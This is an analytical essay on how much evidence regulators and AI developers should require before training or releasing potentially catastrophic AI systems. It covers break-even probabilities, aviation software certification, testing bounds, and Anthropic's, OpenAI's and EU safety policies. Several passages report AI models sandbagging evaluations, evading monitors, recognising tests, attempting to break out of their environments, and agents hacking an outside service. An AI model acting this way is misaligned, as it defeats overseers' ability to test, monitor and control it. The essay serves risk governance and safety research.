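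Withdrawing a model can prevent harm only if the developer notices the trouble in time. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents were doing in July 2026. Withdrawal also cannot make customers forget dangerous instructions the model has given them, or recover stolen weights. A release is reversible only if the worst harm would develop slowly enough for people to stop it.

When training a system that might escape control, the irreversible step may come before release, and perhaps before anyone has tested the finished system. Delay is worthwhile if researchers can use weaker systems to find out whether they could control a stronger one. The possible loss is so large that even a small chance of catastrophe could justify an expensive delay. If weaker systems reveal nothing about stronger ones, waiting has no option value, and a government has to decide whether to allow the training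 at all. Under Sunstein's catastrophic-harm principle, it would compare the worst case with the benefits it would give up, while the ruin argument would require a ban until somebody showed with near-certainty that the system was safe.

A developer might answer that it needs the AI system to protect people from pandemics or war. Taleb and colleagues distrust remedies that add a new systemic danger, and prefer to stop the activity that causes the original one. Hartzell-Nichols's restriction also counts against the developer, because an AI system that might escape control would be a precaution that itself threatened a catastrophe. It would also rule out enforcing a ban by attacking data centres in a nuclear-armed country. It would probably allow governments to agree to pause the largest training runs and send inspectors to check compliance.

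## Standards of proof that rise with the severity of the harm

Governments that agree to pause the largest training runs also have to decide what evidence would end the pause. One view is that people may go ahead with an activity whose risk is uncertain once they have enough evidence that it is safe, and that this evidence should be stronger the worse the possible harm. This view concerns the standard of proof and leaves open who bears the burden of proof.

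### Inductive risk

Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner made the best-known argument about it in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has judged that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that this judgement has to depend on how serious a mistake would be. A company needs very strong evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but it can accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

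Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists do not need to accept hypotheses, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to people who know what is at stake. Rudner had anticipated this objection. A scientist who reports a 1% chance of harm has accepted the hypothesis that the chance is 1%, and must have decided that the evidence for this hypothesis was good enough. Jeffrey's proposal also fails in the cases that matter for the disqualification rule, where scientists have no credible probability to report.

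In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas argued that scientists make such judgements long before they reach a conclusion. She discussed a study of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same liver slides in different years disagreed about how many showed tumours. A pathologist who counts every borderline slide as cancer will rarely miss a real danger but may cause needless regulation, while one who counts none is less likely to cause needless regulation but may miss a real danger. People who test AI models face the same choice when a model gives a partly correct answer to a question about growing a pathogen.

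Douglas later argued that people may use values to decide how much evidence is enough, but not as evidence. Harris and Holm, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, object to the related idea that people should give evidence of danger more weight than evidence of safety, because this would distort their beliefs in the long run. Raising the standard of proof, which Douglas's view allows, avoids this problem. A regulator can believe that a system is probably safe and still refuse to approve it because the possible harm is severe enough to require stronger evidence.

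### The break-even probability

A simple model shows how fast the standard rises. Suppose that releasing an AI system brings a benefit *B* if the system is safe and a loss *L* if it is not, and that withholding it brings neither. If *p* is the chance of harm, releasing the system has a positive expected value when

(1 - *p*) × *B* - *p* × *L* > 0

which rearranges to

*p* < *B* ÷ (*B* + *L*)

| Loss compared with benefit | Break-even chance of harm | Confidence in safety needed |
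|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1/2, or 50% | 50% |
| 100 times as large | 1/101, or about 0.99% | About 99% |
| 1,000,000 times as large | 1/1,000,001, or about 0.0001% | About 99.9999% |

The last row is realistic for extinction. Suppose a system would bring benefits worth $100 billion. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure US agencies use, the loss of eight billion lives would be $80,000 trillion, or 800,000 times the benefit. The chance of the system causing extinction would therefore have to be below about 1 in 800,000 for the benefits to outweigh the expected loss.

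The amount of evidence required grows more slowly than these figures suggest. Suppose people start with a 10% chance that the system is harmful, or odds of 1 to 9. A safe system always passes their test and a harmful one passes one time in ten, so each pass makes the odds of harm ten times smaller. Two passes bring the odds to 1 to 900, which is low enough if the loss is 100 times the benefit. If the loss is a million times the benefit, six passes are enough.

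The starting probability also matters less than one might expect. Someone who initially thought the system 90% likely to be harmful would need seven passes instead of six. Strong evidence can therefore bring people closer to agreement even if they start with different probabilities, which should somewhat reassure anyone who thinks the published estimates are guesses.

However, the calculation assumes that a harmful system's chance of passing one test does not depend on whether it passed the others. A model that can recognise a test and behave well during it may do so all six times, and the last five passes would then add almost no evidence that it is safe. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. More tests of the same kind cannot meet a very high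 standard of proof if they all share a weakness like this.

### When the loss grows without limit

As *L* grows, *B* ÷ (*B* + *L*) approaches zero. No amount of testing reduces a probability to zero, so people who regard extinction as infinitely bad, as Taleb and colleagues do, could never have enough evidence to go ahead. The standard-of-proof view would then forbid everything the disqualification rule forbids, and even a very low credible bound would not meet its standard.

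Gelman's reader replied to Taleb that the loss is finite, which keeps the standard above zero, though perhaps too close to zero to matter. If extinction would also prevent a million times as many future lives, and those lives count equally, the break-even chance in the example falls from 1 in 800,000 to less than 1 in 800 billion. It is hard to imagine evidence about an AI system that could support such a figure. The reply therefore works best for people who give future generations limited weight.

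A better reply is that withholding a system may be dangerous too. Suppose that without the system there is a chance *q* of the same loss from some other cause, such as a pandemic that the system would have prevented. Releasing it is then better when

*p* < (*B* + *q* × *L*) ÷ (*B* + *L*)

As *L* grows, the right-hand side approaches *q* instead of zero. If *q* is 0.1%, the acceptable risk never falls below 0.1%, however bad extinction is. For very large losses, the view therefore means choosing whichever option is less likely to end in catastrophe. That is sensible, but it requires comparing two probabilities that are both hard to estimate. If *q* is zero, or if someone could remove the other danger without the AI system, the original difficulty returns.

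Regulators could also cap the standard by ignoring risks whose probability falls below a fixed threshold. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, notes that the US Supreme Court has sometimes allowed agencies to treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero, but recommends that agencies not ignore a risk merely because it falls below an arbitrary threshold. This caution is reasonable because a threshold would stop the standard from rising for the most severe harms. If the threshold were one in a million, a system with a one in two million chance of disaster would pass whether the disaster would kill a thousand people or everyone.

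It does not help to give up on probabilities. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, describes a method for officials who have several rival models of a situation and cannot tell which is right. They take a weighted average of the best and worst expected results, where α is the weight on the worst. Suppose one model implies that an AI system is certain to cause harm and another that it is certain to be safe. Releasing it gets a positive score when

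(1 - α) × *B* - α × *L* > 0, which means α < *B* ÷ (*B* + *L*)

This is the break-even formula with a measure of pessimism in place of the probability. Farber values the method because, unlike maximin, it also counts the benefits people would lose through caution. But if the loss is a million times the benefit, anyone who gives the worst model more than about a millionth of the weight has to refuse, so the method is practically the same as maximin.

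### Break-even analysis in American regulation

US agencies already use a form of this reasoning. They weigh costs and benefits under Circular A-4, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in 2003 and the Trump administration reinstated in 2025 in place of a 2023 revision. Under the circular, when the science is too uncertain for probabilities, an agency may present "discrete alternative scenarios" and should consider doing more research before it makes a rule. Farber complains that the circular doesn't explain how to construct the scenarios or what to do with them afterwards.

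The circular gives more useful guidance on benefits and costs that agencies cannot quantify. It recommends a threshold or "break-even" analysis, in which the agency works out how large the unquantified benefits would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost. The Department of Homeland Security has done this for counter-terrorism rules by calculating how many attacks a rule would have to prevent, since nobody knows how many it will prevent.

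For AI, an agency could ask how much a rule would have to reduce the risk. A rule that costs *C* is worth having if it lowers the chance of a loss *L* by more than *C* ÷ *L*. With extinction valued at $80,000 trillion, as before, and invented figures for the costs, the results are

Mandatory testing, at $1 billion a year: 1 in 80 million a year

A halt to advanced AI, at $1 trillion a year: 1 in 80,000 a year

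The sceptics in the 2023 study put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, or about 1 in 64,000 a year if the risk is spread evenly. On their estimate, mandatory testing would be worthwhile even if it removed less than a thousandth of the risk, but the halt would have to remove about 80% of it. On the concerned group's estimate of 20%, the halt would have to remove only about half a percent of the risk.

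The two groups could therefore agree on testing without settling their disagreement, because the answer is the same for every estimate between theirs. The halt is a harder question because the sceptics' answer depends on how well it would work. A government that trusts neither group can still use the method, but it has to judge for itself whether a reduction of 1 in 80 million is plausible, which is much easier than estimating the risk.

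Phillips-Robins warns of the opposite danger, that the government might demand "implausibly definite justifications" for measures against catastrophe. If a court struck down a testing rule because the agency could not prove that AI was dangerous, it would be demanding strong proof to justify the precaution but no proof that the technology is safe. He rejects the precautionary principle and wants agencies to calculate costs and benefits even for extreme risks. But he would also require them to explain their reasons in words, because he doubts that anyone should rely only on numbers when multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

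### Aircraft software without a failure rate

Aviation regulators have long approved software whose failure could kill everyone on board without knowing how likely that failure is. They require manufacturers to show that the worse the effects of an aircraft system's failure would be, the less likely it is to happen. For the software in these systems, they instead accept compliance with DO-178C (2011), a standard from the American organisation RTCA. It sorts software into five levels by how much harm a failure could cause, and sets more objectives for the levels with greater potential harm.

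| Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable chance for the system, per flight hour | Software level | Objectives for the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous, such as a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major, such as injuries or a much heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
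| None | No limit | E | 0 |

Engineers can estimate how often a pump or valve will fail because they have records of similar parts wearing out. Software fails when some combination of circumstances exposes a mistake in its design, not through wear, and a billion hours of testing would take more than 100,000 years. DO-178C therefore assigns no failure rate to software at any level, and engineers may not use a level as a failure rate when they calculate the safety of the whole aircraft.

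A higher level requires more thorough evidence that the developers did their work properly. At level C, the tests have to run every statement in the program. At level B, they also have to make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they also have to show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself. For example, if the software allows reverse thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is idle, one pair of tests must differ only in whether the wheels are on the ground, and another only in whether the throttle is idle. Someone other than the developer has to check that the software meets 30 of the objectives at level A, compared with two at level D.

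The certification standard for airliner software is a good counterexample to the idea that nobody should tolerate a danger they cannot quantify. Airliners are extremely safe, and their software has rarely been the main cause of a crash. The standard can still stop a project, because a manufacturer that fails to meet its objectives cannot get its aircraft approved. But those objectives require evidence about how the software was developed, not a probability that it will fail.

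The example is less reassuring about advanced AI. Programmers can trace each part of a flight-control program to a written requirement, but nobody can do this for the billions of numbers inside an AI model. Engineers also learned which practices work partly by investigating crashes, each of which kills at most a few hundred people, whereas no one would be left to learn from an extinction. A defender of the disqualification rule could therefore accept how regulators treat aircraft software and still apply the rule to superintelligence.

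Aviation also shows the danger of misjudging how severe a failure could be. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The software worked as specified, but Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as only "major" because it assumed pilots would quickly correct it. The system therefore did not get the scrutiny due to a catastrophic hazard. AI developers could make the same mistake if they underestimate what a model can do.

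### Anthropic's response to Claude Opus 4

AI companies choose their own safeguards based on a model's capabilities, but sometimes they cannot tell whether a model has reached a dangerous level. Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025 as it prepared to release Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stronger safeguards unless the company had shown that a model was far enough below a threshold for helping people make weapons such as biological ones. Anthropic had shown this for its previous model, but Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on the relevant tests, and Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for the stronger safeguards.

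Anthropic released the model with the safeguards in place. Separate AI classifiers screened for dangerous requests and answers, and more than 100 security controls protected the model's weights. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, which would slow down a thief copying the weights and give staff a chance to notice. Anthropic also said that it had ruled out the need for the next level of protection, and that it might remove the new safeguards if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

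Failing to rule out the capability therefore required added protection rather than a halt. The break-even formula suggests why this can be reasonable. If effective safeguards cost 1% of what the company would lose by withholding the model, they are worth adding at about a hundredth of the risk that would justify withholding it, so weak evidence of danger can be enough to justify them.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy imposed a stronger duty: the company had to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit the company to following those recommendations on its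 own. Anthropic reasons that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of this policy as current.

The standard of proof in the recommendations rises with the danger. A developer should make a strong argument that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. While that risk is merely plausible, the developer could rely on a simple argument that its systems are not capable enough to carry out such sabotage. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer would probably also need to monitor its systems, restrict their access, and show that they have no tendency to deceive. Once AI systems do much of the research behind the safety case, the developer should consider whether those systems have manipulated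 the evidence.

Anthropic's firm commitments are mostly about explaining its decisions. Every three to six months it must publish a report on the risks of its models and explain whether their benefits justify those risks. This is a break-even judgement made without numbers. If the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on other developers' systems also being dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.

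The policy's highest threshold concerns AI that can fully automate AI research or roughly double the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The declaration did not oblige the company to stop. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

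On 30 November, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he said no specific incident had prompted the delay. He still thought stopping AI development was infeasible and undesirable, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The disqualification rule would instead require Anthropic to stop until it had good evidence that it could build AI safely.

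### OpenAI's response to Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closer to requiring a halt. It defines a "Critical" level of capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. In cybersecurity, a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The halt ends when OpenAI has decided what protection is adequate, so it does not depend on anyone measuring the chance of a catastrophe.

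On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then tightened its security controls, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent for dangerous actions, and paused only those internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

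Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models for two weeks, and was still holding back its largest planned run. It attributed the slowdown to both the evidence about Astra and the July incident in which its agents hacked Hugging Face, so the inability to rule out a capability was only part of the cause. The precautions were also expensive, with monitoring alone adding roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covered.

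By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. During one evaluation, the model had found and used two previously unknown flaws in widely used browser software. But *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the company had restarted the large training run on 28 August under new safety requirements, and that it considered the safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, and limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. The halt was therefore partial and short, and OpenAI did not extend it after confirming the danger.

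OpenAI had some evidence that the safeguards worked. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding computer systems in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. But Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers asked it to carry out sabotage.

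It is hard to judge whether this evidence was sufficient, because OpenAI never stated how much it needed. Its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The break-even formula would require a lower risk for a model that could cause ten times as much damage. OpenAI does require stronger safeguards for more capable models, but outsiders cannot check whether the standard has risen far enough without at least a rough figure for the remaining risk.

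The framework can also require less precaution from OpenAI when the company knows less about a danger, which a supporter of the disqualification rule would find backwards. A capability qualifies for the strictest rules only if OpenAI can measure it. The company puts some others, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, in a separate group for further research because it does not yet understand the threat well enough. The measurability requirement is practical, because a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it.

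### The European rule for accepting risk

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets a stricter rule, at least on paper. The Code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers "systemic" risks, which include large-scale cyberattacks, help with making biological weapons and loss of control over AI. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to explain how its practices fit the Code and a similar law in California.

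A company that signs the Code's safety chapter must define in advance which risks it will accept, normally by setting tiers of model capability. When it applies these criteria, it must leave a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty in its assessment and in how well its safeguards work, so greater uncertainty should mean a wider margin.

The company may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If it cannot, it must first take measures to make them acceptable, and restrict, withhold or withdraw the model where necessary. This conditional halt is the closest of these policies to the disqualification rule because a company that cannot reach a conclusion may not go ahead.

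It still does not require a credible bound on the probability of catastrophe. The developer chooses its own criteria and may describe the probability of harm in words instead of numbers. A developer that could not rule out a dangerous capability could assume that the model had it, add safeguards, as Anthropic did, and then find the remaining risk acceptable. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these developers, judges whether that finding rests on good evidence and can challenge it.

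## Asking for an upper bound instead of a best estimate

The European Code requires developers to leave a wider margin when they are less sure of an assessment, but lets them choose how wide. A more exact way to allow for uncertainty is to tolerate a catastrophic risk only if a credible upper bound on its probability, and not just the best estimate, lies below the limit.

Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000, and experts' best estimate for each of two AI systems is 1 in 10,000. People have used the older system for years, but the newer one has had little testing.

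| System | Best estimate | Credible upper bound | Result if the estimate decides | Result if the bound decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| Newer | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | Tolerable | Not tolerable |

An official who saw only the best estimates would treat the two systems alike. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which an organisation accepts a system because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below a threshold of 0.25. The organisation would make the same decision even if the true score could easily be 0.4. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a plan from the AI Futures Project in which outside assessors would estimate each AI company's risk and the government would cap it. Somebody would have to decide whether the cap applied to the best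 estimate or the upper bound.

A critic might reply that the experts simply chose the wrong kind of estimate. If there is a 5% chance that the newer system's risk is 1 in 10 or higher, its average risk is at least

0.05 × 1/10 = 1/200

which is also above the limit. The critic is right that a properly calculated average would expose the problem here. But experts can calculate an average only if they put a weight on every possible value, and a bound requires much less of them.

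### What a clean run of tests can show

The simplest way to obtain a bound is to run many tests and see no failures. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 - *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 - *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

A bound of one in a million therefore needs about three million trials without a failure, and more if there is even one.

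Current safety tests are far smaller. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers that a perfect result on some well-known sets of test prompts would give. No harmful answers to 520 prompts would give a bound of 1 in 174, and no harmful answers to 2,100 prompts, the largest set reviewed, would give a bound of 1 in 701. A model that gave a harmful answer once in 10,000 prompts would pass all 2,100 about 81% of the time, so a pass would be little evidence that a model's rate was lower than that.

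Even these bounds assume that the prompts are independent. Test designers often write many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. If the prompts came in groups of 25 similar versions, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between answers within each group, 520 prompts would carry about as much information as 150 independent ones.

The bound also covers only a single trial. If customers gave a system ten million tasks, a bound of one in a million per task would still allow ten failures. When one failure could be a catastrophe, the regulator needs a bound for the whole period of use, which requires far more tests than tasks.

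Skilled testers can do better than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur imagines a campaign of attacks that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If that campaign failed, the result would be as informative as about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response, when testers are trying to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate. To know that a campaign is this good, testers have to try it on a model they already know is dangerous. AI companies often have such models, but almost none report the results of these trials.

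Testers also tend to check their results as they go. A developer who recalculates an ordinary bound after every test and stops at the first low figure will get a misleading answer, because each check is another chance to get a low figure by luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for bounding the chance that the next task will reveal a previously unseen kind of failure, and the bound remains valid whenever the developer stops. The basic method assumes that testers draw tasks at random from those the system will face in use. An extension allows for a different mix of tasks, but only if testers know how that mix differs from the one in use.

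### Why testing cannot establish extreme reliability

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before AI companies did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that is allowed to fail in at most one in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, testers running one copy would wait over a million years on average to see a failure, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years.

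Fixing faults along the way does not help much, because engineers find the common faults early and those that remain appear too rarely to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from records of six programs and estimated that finding the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. They allowed one exception, a system that receives only one input a month but that testers can run ten times a second, which would need 16 days of testing. Few of the AI systems that people worry about receive inputs so rarely.

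Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different method. They asked what someone with no prior opinion about a program should believe after it has run for *t* hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another *u* hours is

*t* ÷ (*t* + *u*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is only 50%. An observer would need to have seen 999,000 failure-free hours to be 99.9% sure that the next 1,000 will also be failure-free.

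An observer who starts with a favourable opinion needs less testing, but also needs grounds for that opinion, such as the developer's record. If a method has succeeded in all of its *n* previous uses, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2), so a company that had released ten AI models without a disaster could be only about 92% confident about the eleventh. Even that figure assumes the new model is like the old ones, but companies build new models to do things the old ones could not.

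*CUBICS* (2026) describes a similar problem with self-driving cars, which would have to cover an impractical distance to bound the rate of rare catastrophic events. It combines tests, records of use and near misses, and updates the result as evidence arrives. Littlewood and Strigini thought combining evidence this way would help a little, but not enough to establish extreme reliability.

These calculations assume that a program is as likely to fail in use as in testing. That is reasonable for a flight-control program if the tests resemble real flights, because the program does not respond to being tested. But an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently. Suppose a model recognises 99% of three million tests and behaves well in all of those. Only the other 30,000 tests then provide evidence about its normal behaviour, and the bound rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. If the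 model recognises every test, the tests provide no bound. The testers may be unable to tell these cases apart, because the results look the same.

Developers also change their models often. A correction can introduce a new fault, so strictly speaking, the count of clean trials should restart after each change.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

When testing is impossible, scientists can sometimes use theory to calculate an upper bound on the risk. Physicists did this for particle colliders, which some people feared might create a black hole or "strange matter" that would consume the Earth. One of their main arguments was that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe and have not destroyed the Moon or the stars. An influential analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year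 of operation.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose scientists calculate a risk of one in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument contains a serious flaw, and disaster would have a 1 in 100 chance if it did. The result is

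(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00001

or about 1 in 100,000. That is ten thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. If the scientists refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny given to those in leading journals, and many flawed papers don't warrant retraction. The strange-matter analysis had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

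That analysis had a flaw. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than physicists had assumed, since nobody would be alive to observe a destroyed planet. Their corrected bound, less than one in a trillion a year, was lower than the original, so the mistake was harmless. But the experts had missed it while relying on the analysis to show that the collider was safe.

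The later safety review for the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes would quickly evaporate. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. If both arguments failed, the long lives of certain dense stars showed that the black holes could not consume the Earth quickly. Ord and colleagues praised the use of several arguments because a later one can still hold when an earlier one fails. But they thought the review needed more work because nobody had estimated how likely it was to be wrong.

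The physicists never published a probability, although *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the review, mentioned a probability of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. The chance of a mistake in the argument is so much larger that a figure this small has little practical meaning.

Ord and colleagues denied that their reasoning would forbid every act, even dropping a pencil, because an act with no plausible way of destroying the world is no more dangerous than not doing it. They also accepted that their argument might be flawed. But even someone who thought it 90% likely to be flawed would have to raise the one-in-a-billion figure in the example to about one in a million.

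The formula has a weakness when the aim is an upper bound. The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is usually a guess, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it is. Anyone who refuses to guess has to assume that disaster is certain if the argument is flawed, which makes the bound about 1 in 1,000 in this example. Two arguments that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed could lower the bound to about 1 in a million, but only if their flaws were independent.

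### What researchers have bounded for AI

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined how doubts accumulate in a safety case. They took a small part of an argument that an AI system could not give much help to cyberattackers. It had seven components, all of which had to be true. A reader who wanted to be 95% confident in the conclusion had to be about 99.3% confident in each one:

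0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

They expected this to be very hard to do for judgements about the future, and harder still for a whole safety case. Several independent arguments for the same claim might help. They left open whether anyone could reach the confidence needed for catastrophic harms.

Barrett and colleagues also separate the probability stated in a claim from people's confidence in the argument for it. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that the risk of catastrophe is below one in a million. If the risk would be 1 in 100 in the remaining 5% of cases, those cases alone contribute

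0.05 × 0.01 = 1/2,000

A bound at 95% confidence is therefore much too weak for a catastrophe. Statistical confidence is fairly easy to improve, since 14 million clean trials instead of three million would raise it to 99.9999%. But more trials would not show that the tests resemble real use.

Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its situation. An outside review found serious problems with the argument's assumptions. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the safety case did not define severe harm, although another of the company's papers describes it as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". The safety case also assumed that a person under ordinary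 supervision could not cause such harm without exceptional stealth. The six reviewers found counterexamples, including a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024, which crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone needing to hide anything. The reviewers found a gap in the argument that DeepMind had missed, though they did not show that Gemini was dangerous.

Other researchers have tried to calculate the risk itself. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Each combines the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. Nine security experts gave estimates and confidence intervals for one of the models, and language models simulating experts gave estimates for the others. The researchers then sampled from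 these ranges many times to produce a distribution of yearly economic damage.

The results suggested that current AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine cases. But Murray and colleagues advised against using the exact numbers to make decisions yet. Their ranges of expert opinion about particular crimes do not bound the chance of a catastrophe.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to turn AI companies' capability thresholds into limits on expected harm. For cyberattacks, they started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They had to choose illustrative values for much of the rest, such as how much harm depends on who can use a model. For biological weapons, the evidence was too thin to support any number. Researchers can therefore roughly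 estimate frequent harms with past records, but have not managed to do so for rarer, more severe ones.

### Objections to relying on bounds

One problem is that an upper bound may depend on who provides it. In the cyberattack study, the language models predicted less total risk than the human experts and were also less uncertain, so a government that consulted the models would get a lower bound. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early work on AI risk has to rely heavily on expert judgement because there are few precedents, and notes that American nuclear regulators also use expert judgement.

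The same expert opinions can also produce very different upper figures, depending on how the analyst combines them and how reliable the analyst considers the experts. For Lohn's two experts who were 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, Dempster's rule gave a Plausibility of 0.042, but Yager's rule, which treats disagreement between experts as ignorance, gives 0.32. If the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable, both rules give nearly 0.6.

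*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that decision-makers often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason to consult experts, but it doesn't justify treating their highest figure as a credible upper bound.

A second objection is that the upper bounds we can justify may never be low enough. In the earlier example of a system with benefits worth $100 billion, the limit on the probability of extinction was about 1 in 800,000. Testers would need 2.4 million trials in which the system had a realistic opportunity to cause extinction but did not, and nobody could safely run even one. A theoretical argument does not solve the problem if it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed.

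If no system that poses a realistic threat of extinction could ever pass, the requirement is in practice a ban, and its supporters should defend it as one. They may be able to, since evidence is lacking. But they cannot present it as a test that a careful developer could expect to meet.

British nuclear regulators got around a similar difficulty with guidelines that, as Littlewood and Strigini report, did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. Engineers who wanted a safer plant had to add separate protection. If a second barrier failed once in 1,000 times, and the two failed independently, both would fail only once in ten million times.

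A developer could likewise assume that an AI model will sometimes misbehave and rely on separate controls to prevent disaster. This is more promising than trying to prove the model almost perfect, but an AI model, unlike a nuclear plant's software, might try to disable those controls. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that attacks on the systems that provide assurance can themselves lead to harm. They studied a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and found that such customers would also need safety cases from the model's developer, which developers do not currently provide.

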